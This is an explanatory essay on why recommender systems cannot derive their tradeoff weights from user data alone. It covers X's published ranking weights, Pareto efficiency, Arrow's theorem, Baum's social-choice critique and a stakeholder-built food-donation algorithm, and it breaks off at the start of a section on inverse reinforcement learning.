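# Why recommender systems cannot set their own tradeoffs, and what follows when designers choose the signals of value

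## How a recommender weighs one outcome against another

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a large pool. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Music services, online shops and job sites also use recommenders. The main difference from a search engine is that people mostly use a recommender without typing a query, so the software has to work from the data the platform already has about the user and the items.

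Almost any item can lead to more than one outcome. A post may get a like, start a quarrel in the replies, hold someone's attention for a minute, or annoy them enough that they mute the author. A feed has only one order, so its operator needs a rate for trading one outcome against another. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) argued that no procedure can derive these rates from users' behaviour, ratings or votes alone, so designers have to choose what counts as value. Several of the team worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, so the claim comes partly from people who build such systems.

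### From a pool of items to a feed

Most large recommenders follow the same few steps. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. Its methods take little compute and are deliberately overinclusive. The ranking step gives each candidate a number, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes as an attempt to capture the value of showing that item to that user in that context. Many platforms then re-rank the top items by comparing them with each other, for instance to avoid showing ten football videos in a row.

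X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For you" feed, so outsiders can examine these steps unusually closely. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the August 2026 release, each fresh request gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. The system scores them and keeps 50, of which the user sees 35. The extra posts replace any that a later visibility check removes.

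A recommender ranks candidates in two steps. First, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways. X's model makes about sixty estimates per post, including the probability of a like, reply, repost, copied link, mute, block or report, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. These actions are called engagement. Making the estimates is an ordinary statistical problem, because the platform can compare them with what users go on to do and correct the model. Second, the recommender combines the estimates into a single score. The platform can't check that score in a comparable way until someone has specified what it should measure.

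### The value function

The value function is the formula that does this combining. In its usual form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(outcome 1) + w₂ × P(outcome 2) + … + wₙ × P(outcome n)

Each P is the predicted probability of an outcome for one user and one item, and each weight w sets how much that outcome counts. Unwelcome outcomes get negative weights. X's documentation describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities. Most large platforms do something similar, though in practice value functions also include terms that are not predictions of user actions, such as the credibility of a source.

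Take two posts and two outcomes. Post A is the more likeable one and post B is the one people answer.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score, both weights 1 | Score, like 1 and reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

A ranks first when likes and replies have equal weight, and B ranks first when the reply weight is 5. The order flips when a reply counts for exactly 1.5 likes. The four probabilities don't determine whether the weight should be above or below 1.5. Even perfect predictions of who will reply wouldn't determine how much a reply is worth.

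Setting equal weights is still a value judgement, because it treats a like and a reply as worth the same. A purely chronological feed needs no value function or weights, but it also favours some people over others, because users who want a wide audience will flood the platform with posts to stay at the top, as Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* points out.

X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The walkthrough of that release gives a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 40 times the like weight for copying a link. A report has a weight of minus 234. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take that action. No term in the formula counts likes or reports already received, so people misread the weights when they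 said that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model puts the chance of a report at one in ten thousand, the report term subtracts about 0.023 from the score, roughly what a 5% chance of a like adds.

Part of a weight corrects for how rare an outcome is, and comments in X's code give this as a reason for the large weights. But rarity can't determine the whole weight. Suppose replies are a tenth as common as likes, and the designer sets the reply weight at ten times the like weight so that both have about the same influence on a typical score. The designer has then decided that likes and replies should have equal influence, and that decision doesn't come from the data.

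The weights also change over time. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reported that in the March 2023 formula a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, which made a reply worth 54 likes. By August 2026 a reply was worth 10 likes. Some of that drop may reflect new models or a change in how often people reply, and the published numbers do not show how much came from such technical reasons and how much from a new view of what replies are good for. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that frequent adjustment is normal in the industry. The August figures are already out of date. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the December 2026 code, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and reports that the penalty for "not interested" grew from 43.2 in August to 55.72. Only the ratios between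 weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change how posts are ranked. Measured in likes, the penalty shrank slightly, from about 86 to about 79.

X's engineers also made choices outside the sum. In the August code, each additional post by the same author loses part of its score (the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%), and posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75% of theirs. The code also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for certain original posts by people with whom the viewer has a mutual follow. Of the two posts above, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.32 under the ordinary August weights. If A qualifies for the mutual-follow bonus and B does not, A's score rises to 0.45 and it ranks first again. The predictions are the same in both cases, and the order changes because X's engineers decided that conversation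 between acquaintances should get extra weight.

### Pareto efficiency

Economists have a standard way to avoid at least some of these judgements. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. An option is Pareto efficient if nothing available dominates it, which means that any improvement on one measure has to cost something on another. Dominated options can go, whatever the weights. A post C with a 0.03 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply loses to both A and B under every pair of positive weights, so a designer can drop it without saying anything about how likes compare with replies. (The designer does have to say that replies are good. If many of them are insults, the reply weight ought perhaps to be negative, and then C no longer loses to B in every case.)

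Once C is eliminated, Pareto efficiency cannot decide between A and B, because neither dominates the other. In *E Pluribus Unum*, Chia, Attanasio and colleagues (2023) likewise pointed out that when one whole recommender model is ahead on one metric and a rival is ahead on another, there is no well-defined "best" without further assumptions. The difficulty grows with the number of metrics, because an option that is ahead on even one of them is not dominated. With sixty predicted outcomes, dominance would probably eliminate few options.

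Chia and colleagues ran EvalRS 2022, a contest in which some 50 teams recommended songs to listeners. They judged the entries on accuracy, on fairness across groups of users and artists, and on behavioural tests, such as whether a wrong guess was at least in the right genre. To name a winner, they had to combine these scores into one. They began with a plain average and later switched to a weighted mean, after rescaling each metric by how far an entry beat a baseline, relative to the best earlier entry. In retrospect they regarded the scoring as the contest's main weakness, because the rescaling mixed up putting metrics on a common scale with deciding how much each one matters. They advise practitioners to make the second decision openly, for example by stating that accuracy counts twice as much as fairness.

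A weighted sum with positive weights always selects a Pareto-efficient option, and changing the weights can change which one, but some Pareto-efficient options are never selected, whatever the weights. Post D, with a 0.065 chance of a like and a 0.035 chance of a reply, is a compromise between A and B, and neither dominates it. But D never ranks first. It loses to A when the reply weight is below 1.5, to B when the weight is above 1.5, and to both at 1.5. A designer who thinks balanced posts are the valuable ones would need a different formula, so adding up the outcomes is also a choice, though a less visible one than the weights.

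### What gets traded, and for whom

Weighing likes against replies is a small example of the many tradeoffs in recommender systems. Stray and colleagues distinguish tradeoffs between people, between types of stakeholder and between values.

Tradeoffs between people arise even if everyone wants the same kind of thing. A platform may be able to serve a badly served minority much better by serving the majority slightly worse. Stray and colleagues describe one method that accepts small losses for well-served users wherever they bring large gains to others, so as to maximise the total. Both the old and the new arrangement might be Pareto efficient. Preferring the new one means assuming that gains and losses to different people can be added together, which not everyone would accept.

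A recommender's stakeholders want different things. Lawfare's account of Instagram's ranking lists users, who may want enjoyable and accurate content and more say over what they see; advertisers, who do not want their ads next to harmful posts; and the company, which has to enforce its rules and satisfy regulators. Creators also have a stake, and Spotify tries to give less popular artists some exposure, partly because they may leave if a few stars get all the listening.

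Values can also conflict within a single person's feed. Entertaining items may satisfy a user tonight, while informative ones would do more for them over a year. Inferring that someone has an illness might help them by getting them information early, but privacy is a reason not to do it. Adding political diversity to a news service may reduce short-term engagement, though it sometimes increases it, and Stray and colleagues note that not every apparent tradeoff is inherent. Better recommendations for one group of users need not make anyone else's worse, but items compete for limited attention, so some conflict between creators is hard to avoid.

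### Where the numbers come from

To act on any of these values, a designer needs data that bear on them. Stray and colleagues name three main sources.

Behavioural signals (clicks, plays, shares, purchases and time spent) are by far the most plentiful, because users produce them just by using the product. But they are only indirectly linked to value. For example, if older people read more slowly, ranking by time spent on an article will overstate how satisfied they are.

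Some platforms ask users directly about the value of what they are shown. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were "worth their time", and YouTube asks them to rate earlier recommendations. Only a very small fraction of users see such questions, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. The value function can include these predicted answers just as it includes predicted clicks.

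The remaining source is human annotation, where paid raters, editors or users who flag content attach labels to items. Sweden's public broadcaster asks its editors to rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan. Annotation is expensive, and raters often disagree about contested categories such as hate speech.

Each source adds a column to the table of predictions. A platform with all of them has P(click), P("worth my time") and an editor's score for importance, but it still lacks a rate for trading one against another. Most columns are also proxies, measured in place of something that nobody can measure directly, and they tend to drift from their targets once somebody optimises for them, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

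### Four levels of objective

The common claim that a platform "maximises engagement" could mean four different things, as Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Their paper, which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, sorts objectives by where in the organisation they operate.

| Level | What it is for | Typical measures |
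|---|---|---|
| Topline | Goals for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking content |
| Holdback | Team goals over 6 to 12 months, judged against users who did not get the new features | Change in views, daily users, quality |
| Launch | Deciding whether to release a feature after a test of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, views, quality |
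| Value function | Scoring one item for one user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

A company that wants people to keep coming back can look for the reply weight that best achieves this, instead of deciding for itself what a reply is worth, as in the worked example. Platforms do this to some extent, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to estimate the weights that maximise long-term retention (whether users keep returning over weeks or months). Experiments must be large and slow, so platforms can try only a few combinations. Estimates from ordinary usage data are biased by unobserved differences between users that are difficult to correct for.

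If somebody solved that statistical problem, the value judgement would lie in choosing retention as the topline goal, and the weights would follow from it. This would be a gain, because one explicit choice is easier to examine than sixty obscure ones. But somebody would still have to make that choice, and in practice platforms seldom stop at one goal. They put weight on the quality of items partly in the hope of better retention, but also to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores, and sometimes for ethical reasons. With several topline goals, platforms must again decide how much each should count.

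### The claim and its two readings

In a passage on tuning the weights of a ranking function, Stray and colleagues write that there is "no purely 'bottom up' way of making tradeoffs", so designers must in the end choose some overall objectives or "ground truth" signals to serve as measures of value. A ground-truth signal here is an observable quantity that a designer decides to treat as the measure of value and then uses to judge other signals. In machine learning the phrase ordinarily means the correct answers that a model learns to reproduce, but here what counts as correct is partly the designer's decision.

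Stray and colleagues describe a study at Twitter that took users' "see less often" clicks as the ground truth and inferred the value of other actions from them. They also describe Bayesian optimisation, which searches efficiently for the weights that do best on some overall measure. The search cannot begin until the designer can rate any combination of results. In their example, the designer must decide whether a product is better or worse if people view more items but spend less time and report lower satisfaction, because no search procedure can answer that.

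The passage offers little argument for the claim. The paper supports it a few pages earlier by saying that there is no "entirely bottom-up or value-neutral method of ethics" and citing Seth Baum's work on social choice in AI. The same pages express the hope that the opinions of users and other stakeholders will inform the tradeoffs, so the claim is not a defence of leaving everything to engineers. The 2024 journal version of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* repeats the claim word for word and lists as an open problem the lack of a widely agreed process for bringing stakeholders into such decisions.

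How much the claim rules out depends on what "bottom up" means. If a method is bottom-up only when the designer makes no value judgement at all, the claim is true as long as every method requires the designer to make at least one, however modest. If a method is bottom-up whenever users' input mostly determines the tradeoffs, the claim rules out much more and is probably false, because something close to such a method has already been used.

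*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes an online system that matched donated food with volunteer drivers and recipient organisations. Drivers, donors, recipients and non-profit staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences, including how much efficiency to give up for equity. The system then used these models to vote on their behalf under the Borda rule, which gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. The project's researchers reported that the resulting algorithm distributed food better and that participants saw it as fairer. The people affected had far more say in setting the tradeoffs than they would on any large social platform, though someone still had to decide which groups would take part and choose the Borda rule over other ways of counting.

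## Why votes and ratings cannot settle the tradeoffs by themselves

Stray and colleagues did not think designers could avoid deciding what a reply is worth by having users vote on the weights, or by collecting users' ratings of several feeds and adopting the one with the best average. They cited Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in support.

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, discussed AI systems designed to act on the combined ethical views of society. Turning individual views into a group decision is called social choice. Elections do it, and so do markets, where people with more money have more say. Baum argued that society has many combined views rather than one, and that designers pick among them when they decide whose views count (standing), how to measure those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation).

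### Standing, measurement and aggregation

The main example of standing in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Driving faster saves the passengers time and exposes everyone else to some extra pollution, but only the passengers have standing. A feed that learns from its users' clicks likewise leaves out people who never open the app, even if a false rumour about them is spreading there. Baum explains that democratic theorists disagree about such cases. Some would give a say to everyone subject to a decision, and others to everyone affected by it. Only the second, broader principle clearly covers the target of the rumour.

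Measuring what people value requires choosing a procedure, such as voting, surveys, observing behaviour or brain imaging. If people had one consistent set of values, any sound procedure would find it. But Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which estimates of how heavily people discount the future ran from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means valuing later gains above present ones, and an infinite rate means giving the future no weight. Part of the spread came from asking about different things, such as money and health, but much of it apparently came from the method. A recommender needs such a rate to weigh an entertaining evening against a better-informed year, and a designer who wants a particular answer can probably find a method that produces it.

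Aggregation combines the separate views into one, and Baum uses Tay to show how this can go wrong. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and it soon picked up obscenities from a minority who sent them repeatedly. Each message in effect counted as a vote, so people who sent more messages had more influence. Engagement data have the same bias unless designers correct for it, because someone who scrolls for five hours a day leaves far more clicks than someone who looks in twice a week. Giving each person one vote would fix that, but it would also let a majority override a small group every time.

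In the 2024 paper, Baum calls it circular to derive these three decisions from society's combined values, because the decisions determine what those values turn out to be. People could vote on who should have a vote, for example, but that vote would need an electorate too. Baum's example is women's suffrage, which women in the United States and elsewhere first got when men voted to give it to them. He cites Mahendra Prasad's name for this difficulty, the "democratic imposition problem".

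The regress shows that at least one decision has to come from outside the procedure. That doesn't mean all starting points are equally arbitrary, or that a bad start can never be corrected. The men who voted for women's suffrage widened the electorate that made later decisions. A platform could similarly start with a rough sample of users and let them decide whom to add. But the outcome might still depend on the first sample, which the platform would have chosen.

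### One set of ratings, two winners

An invented example shows how much these decisions can matter. A platform tests two feeds on three equally large groups of users and asks each group to rate each feed out of 10. Later it also asks the people who make the content for their ratings.

| | Feed P | Feed Q |
|---|---|---|
| User group 1 | 10 | 6 |
| User group 2 | 10 | 6 |
| User group 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Mean of the user groups | 7 | 6 |
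| Lowest rating from a user group | 1 | 6 |
| Content creators | 0 | 9 |
| Mean including creators | 5.25 | 6.75 |

Among users, P has the higher mean, but Q is better if the platform cares most about the worst-off group. Moving from Q to P gives groups 1 and 2 four points each and takes five points from group 3. Choosing by the mean means counting the eight points gained as more important than the five lost. Someone who judges a feed by its least satisfied users disagrees, and collecting more ratings won't resolve the disagreement, because the two sides already agree on the ratings.

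Adding the creators changes who counts but not the formula, and Q now wins on the mean too. Q overtakes P once creators have more than 10% of the total weight, which is less than a user group has. If the platform weights each person equally and creators are 1% of the people involved, P stays ahead. So even a platform committed to including everyone must decide whether creators count as individuals or as one of several interests.

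Changing the rating question can also change the result. Suppose users were originally asked "How much did you enjoy this feed?" and the platform instead asks whether they would want the feed for the next year. If groups 1 and 2 now give P an 8 and nothing else changes, P's mean drops to 5.67 and Q wins when only users' ratings are counted.

Each of these set-ups is defensible, and Baum thinks this leaves room for manipulation. Designers can choose the one most likely to deliver the result they already want. A company with commercial reasons to prefer P could average the users' ratings and truthfully say that it had followed them.

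A designer who trades accuracy against speed in software faces a milder version of the same problem. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a paper on recommenders that serve several parties, explains that in ordinary multi-objective optimisation one decision-maker makes the tradeoffs and lives with them, while in a recommender the gains and losses fall on different people, who may not accept the tradeoffs. The paper also warns that even after someone has chosen a rule for combining interests, it is extremely hard to predict how the rule will affect each party once the system is running. People asked to vote on such a rule would therefore be voting without fully knowing its effects.

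### Arrow's theorem

Asking people to rank the options instead of rating them numerically has its own difficulty, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three equally large groups each rank three feed policies: friends' posts first, news first and video first.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Friends | News | Video |
| Group 2 | News | Video | Friends |
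| Group 3 | Video | Friends | News |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer Friends to News, so Friends wins that vote by two to one. News beats Video by the same margin, and Video beats Friends. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each group's own ranking is consistent. If the platform holds a vote between two policies and then puts the winner against the third, the policy left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the feed.

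In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose that there are at least two voters (and finitely many) and at least three options. No rule for turning the voters' rankings into a group result can satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Collective ordering.** The result is a complete ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
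- **Pareto.** If every voter ranks A above B, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's order of A and B depends only on how the voters order A and B, and not on where they put C.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others think.

Pairwise majority voting can fail to produce a collective ordering, as the three feed policies show. The Borda rule always produces a ranking, but it violates independence. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the food-donation system, explains the rule with two voters and three options. One voter ranks them a, b, c and the other b, c, a. A first place earns two points and a second place one, so b wins with 3 points to a's 2 and c's 1. Without c, a and b tie with one point each, although neither voter has changed how they rank the two.

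A platform may not need all of the conditions. It needs a winning policy, not a complete ranking of policies, and it may never encounter the combinations of views that cause problems. If people vote on a single weight, and each person has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it, the median favourite beats every rival and no cycle can arise. When people vote on several weights at once, this guarantee generally no longer holds.

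People may also vote tactically, misreporting what they want. Baum cites results from the 1970s by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showing that, under common conditions, no voting system can remove the incentive to do this. In recommenders, creators have such an incentive because, as Stray and colleagues point out, they usually gain by arguing that their work is relevant to as many users as possible.

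Voting can still be useful, and countries hold elections despite Arrow's theorem. But somebody has to decide which of its conditions to give up, and the voters' rankings don't determine which one.

### What ratings add, and what they need

Ratings escape Arrow's theorem because, unlike rankings, they record how much people care. Baum presents strength of preference as one solution to Condorcet's cycle. If groups 1 and 2 only slightly prefer News to Video, while group 3 strongly prefers Video, then Video may be the best choice. Averaging the ratings always gives a ranking without cycles, respects unanimous preferences, and gives nobody dictatorial power. The order of two feeds also depends only on their own ratings.

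But adding up ratings requires a point to mean the same thing for everyone. In the example of feeds P and Q, with the creators left out, Group 3 rated P at 1 and Q at 6. Its members may be cautious people for whom each point stands for a bigger difference in satisfaction. If one of their points is worth more than 1.6 of anybody else's, Q has the higher total. The ratings cannot show whether this is true, because they would be the same either way.

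One fix is to rescale the ratings so that every group's best feed scores 1 and its worst scores 0, but this brings back the failure of independence that ratings were supposed to avoid. With just P and Q, each group gives a 1 to its favourite and a 0 to the other, and P wins by 2 to 1. Suppose the platform adds feed R, which groups 1 and 2 rate at 0 and group 3 rates at 1 before rescaling. No group prefers R to P or Q. But R is now at the bottom of the scale for groups 1 and 2, which lifts their rescaled rating of Q from 0 to 0.6, and Q beats P by 2.2 to 2.

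Some people also refuse to put a number on certain values. Baum mentions research on "protected" values, which people won't trade against anything else. One user may think that a platform should never show graphic violence, and another that it should never hide footage of a war. Taken literally, both preferences are infinitely strong, and they conflict. The designer can cap their strength, but this misrepresents what both users said.

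### The case for asking people anyway

Baum notes that someone might still favour social choice on procedural grounds, because people should have a say in decisions that affect them and programmers have no special right to impose their ethics on everybody else. He thinks a weaker version of this argument holds. Designers can't avoid imposing their own views about standing, measurement and aggregation, but social choice may reduce how much they impose. For a recommender the reduction could be considerable, since a designer who chooses a panel and a voting rule leaves far more undecided than one who chooses sixty weights.

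Another reason to rely on votes and ratings is that a crowd may be wiser than one person. Baum doesn't dispute this, but he points out that the argument depends on a standard for what counts as a wiser decision. If the standard is the crowd's own opinion, the argument is circular. If it comes from elsewhere, somebody has already made the ethical choice that the crowd was supposed to make.

Baum also considers designers who want to pass ethics on to society because they would prefer not to think about it. He rejects this reason outright, since they would have to make ethical decisions to set up the process.

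Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) reach a similar position in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. (This is Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, not the Baum discussed so far.) They compare combining different people's views with weighing the considerations in a single case. In their example, a moderation system must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child during the Vietnam War. One consideration favours removing it, the protection of children, and two favour keeping it, public access and the historical record. If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, the photograph stays. If any consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is acceptable. The result depends on the rule for combining the considerations, which are the same in both cases.

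Baum and Slavkovik argue that if a company asks the public what to do with the photograph instead of choosing a rule itself, it only moves the ethical choice, often to a place where it is harder to see, because someone still has to decide whom to ask and how to count the answers. The two authors ask for systems that make their assumptions explicit and leave them open to challenge and revision, rather than for an end to social choice.

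They also revive a condition from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that some matters should be left to the individual concerned, whatever the majority thinks. Sen proved that no rule can always guarantee even this modest amount of liberty together with certain other desirable conditions, so a designer who insists on it has to give up one of the others. Still, the condition suits recommenders better than elections, because a platform can give each user a different feed, while a country must have one government. Users who prefer news and users who prefer video don't have to agree on what everyone sees. Personal feeds remove many conflicts between users, but they do less for creators, who compete for the same attention, and nothing for people outside the platform who are affected by it.

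### A ranking function built by stakeholders

Even if designers have to set up the process, stakeholders may still be able to make the most important choices. Lee and colleagues tested this idea with 412 Food Rescue, the Pittsburgh non-profit that runs the food-donation service. Staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, more than 100 times on a busy day. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Choosing the nearest recipient kept the drive short, but many donors were in wealthier areas, so efficiency conflicted with need. Staff were unsure how to balance the two.

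The study lasted a year and had 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. (One "volunteer" was a couple who took part together.) Fifteen participants completed all the individual sessions.

Each participant began by looking at 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of possible recipients and choosing which of the two should get a donation. The recipients differed on eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate of the neighbourhood and the number of weeks since the last donation. From these choices the researchers estimated a list of weights β for each participant, so that a recipient with features x had the score

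μ(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

This is a weighted sum, like a platform's value function, but the weights come from one person's judgements. The statistical model includes random variation around each score, so it allows for a participant who is sometimes inconsistent.

Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand, for example by giving points for a high poverty rate. They then compared their rule with the learned model, looked at cases where the two disagreed, and chose the one that better represented their views. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model. The learned model's agreement with fresh answers ranged from 56% for one volunteer to 94% for a food pantry employee.

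For each new donation, all 23 models rank the eligible recipients and the Borda rule combines the rankings. Nearly all the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role, so the models don't have equal votes. The researchers set each group's share of the vote by averaging the participants' suggestions.

| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
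| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

A staff member's model has about five times the influence of a recipient organisation's. Participants said this was because the staff knew the whole operation, and the donors agreed that their own group should have the least say. This is a small-scale case of Baum's regress, because the participants first voted on how many votes each group should have, and averaging their answers meant treating them as equals in that earlier vote.

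### How well it worked

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with those the staff had made. The algorithm spread the food more evenly. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one organisation gets them all, fell from 68 under the staff's choices to 42 under the algorithm's. Picking recipients at random gave 32. The half of the organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations, up from about 5%. More food also went to poor areas. The median poverty rate around the chosen recipients rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. The median driving distance fell slightly, from 6.15 miles to 5.5, although the staff's organisation had worried that fairness would mean longer drives.

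These figures come from a simulation, and the researchers had not yet used the system in the field when the paper appeared. The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or did not take the type of food being donated, but it applied only some of the constraints that staff had faced. For instance, if a nearby food pantry had turned down a delivery, the record would show a longer drive to another recipient, while the simulated algorithm might still have sent the food to the nearby pantry.

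A bigger limitation is that the study compared the algorithm with overworked staff choosing by hand, not with an algorithm whose weights an engineer had set. An engineer told to favour poorer areas and keep drives short might have produced an equally good one. So the results show that a function built by stakeholders can perform well, but not that the stakeholders' involvement caused the improvement.

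In the interviews, all the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer and more trustworthy to them. The process also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared above all about short drives. The volunteers' models varied, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One staff member concluded that she had probably been hearing mostly from the people who complained. This somewhat supports the idea that a crowd knows things that designers don't.

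One volunteer, though, trusted the organisation less after she saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors she cared about most. She still called the algorithm fair, because everyone had helped to build it.

### What the researchers still decided

Lee and colleagues decided who could take part. They replied to volunteers who had answered an email, and all but one of the resulting group were white. They did not include the people who eat the food, partly because they usually didn't know where it came from and partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead.

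The researchers also chose the eight factors, selecting those that came up most often in earlier interviews and had reliable data. They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have prompted biased answers. Participants did get to comment on the Borda rule, and most of the comments were favourable, but three people struggled to think of an alternative to compare it with.

The method of asking also affected the weights people gave. In paired comparisons, one staff member gave most weight to practical matters such as travel time, but when she wrote her own rule, she favoured income and poverty. She chose the model learned from her comparisons, calling her written rule appealing but less realistic. A participant from a shelter kept his handwritten rule because he thought that policy should follow from principles and not from case-by-case reactions, even though the rule matched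 only 76% of his fresh answers and the learned model matched 90%. Letting participants choose between the two methods was a good response to the measurement problem, but the researchers had decided which two to offer.

The stakeholders set the weights, and even the size of each group's vote. This counts against the broader reading of the claim by Stray and colleagues, but not against the narrower one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their own views may also have influenced how they interpreted what participants said.

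*Automating Food Drop* (2024) describes a system that matches drivers carrying rejected truckloads of food with food banks that can take them. The researchers chose the matching algorithm in the usual way, using a mathematical model and experiments. This is quicker than a year of interviews, and it may be adequate where the people affected agree about the goal.

Moving the participatory method to a social network would be hard. The participants in Pittsburgh considered eight factors and could picture what each one meant. X's model predicts about sixty outcomes for every post, and few users could say how much a copied link should count. The food algorithm took five seconds to rank recipients for one donation, which is far too slow for a feed, although a platform could use people's judgements to set the weights in advance. The participants also agreed on a good deal from the start. Every group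 put distance among its three most important factors and favoured needier recipients. Lee and colleagues say they don't know how well the method would work with polarised opinions, which a large platform could hardly avoid.

### Juries and assemblies

A platform that can't interview millions of users for a year can still ask a small group to decide for the rest. In a digital jury, a panel of users votes on a disputed case, usually whether a post breaks the rules. By 2025 the Chinese platforms Douyin and Sina Weibo had juries of users who voted on moderation cases without seeing each other's votes. A yes-or-no question about one post is much easier to put to a jury than a question about weights, and Arrow's theorem does not apply when there are only two answers.

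*Jury Learning* (2022) describes a way of using juries at scale. A model learns to predict how individual annotators would label a comment, and the system reports the verdict of a simulated jury of such people. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels has an implicit jury of whoever happened to do the labelling. The method makes the jury's composition explicit, but a moderator still has to decide whose judgments count, for instance how many members should come from a group that is often the target of abuse.

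People may not accept a jury's decisions. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, compared juries with paid contractors, algorithms and panels of experts. Their results suggested that expert oversight has benefits, and they concluded that people who disagree with an outcome will challenge the legitimacy of any process that produces it.

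Citizens' assemblies are better suited to broad questions. Organisers choose members by lot, give them time to hear evidence and talk to each other, and ask for a recommendation. Researchers have proposed that platforms convene such assemblies for contested policies. An assembly could compare the results of several tested feeds, including how each affected creators and the least satisfied users, and say which it preferred. Engineers could then look for weights that produce similar results, so the assembly would not have to discuss the weight of a reply.

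The organisers would still decide whether to draw members from the platform's users or from the general public, which feeds to test and which results to report. Discussion may not improve people's judgement either. Baum notes that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that philosophers have done much of their best moral thinking alone. Stray and colleagues list user juries and metrics that several stakeholder groups design together as possible ways to resolve tradeoffs, but say neither is well developed yet.

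## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what users value

Panels and assemblies are slow, and a platform already has a record of nearly everything its users do, so it could try to infer what they value from that record. Economists call this revealed preference. If someone takes A when B was available, economists infer that the person prefers A. Paul Samuelson used the idea in 1948 to derive consumers' preferences from what they buy. The approach suits recommenders because clicks are plentiful and the designer does not seem to need an opinion about what is good for people.

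Standard recommenders assume that each user has a single utility function, which measures how much they benefit from each option, and always picks the option with the highest utility (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, *Recommendation and Temptation*, 2024). These assumptions can fail because, as Stray and colleagues point out, users may be uninformed, coerced or addicted, may have learned to expect little, or may want something that isn't on offer. In the model from *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), inferring preferences from choices (revealed preference) is reasonable only where impulse plays no part.

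A platform that wants to solve these problems with a better model of people's mistakes needs more than data, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### Inferring goals from actions

In reinforcement learning, software receives a reward function, which scores its actions, and learns behaviour that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function they seem to be pursuing. A recommender that had a user's reward function could rank items unlike anything the user had seen, which is harder for a system that only imitates past choices.

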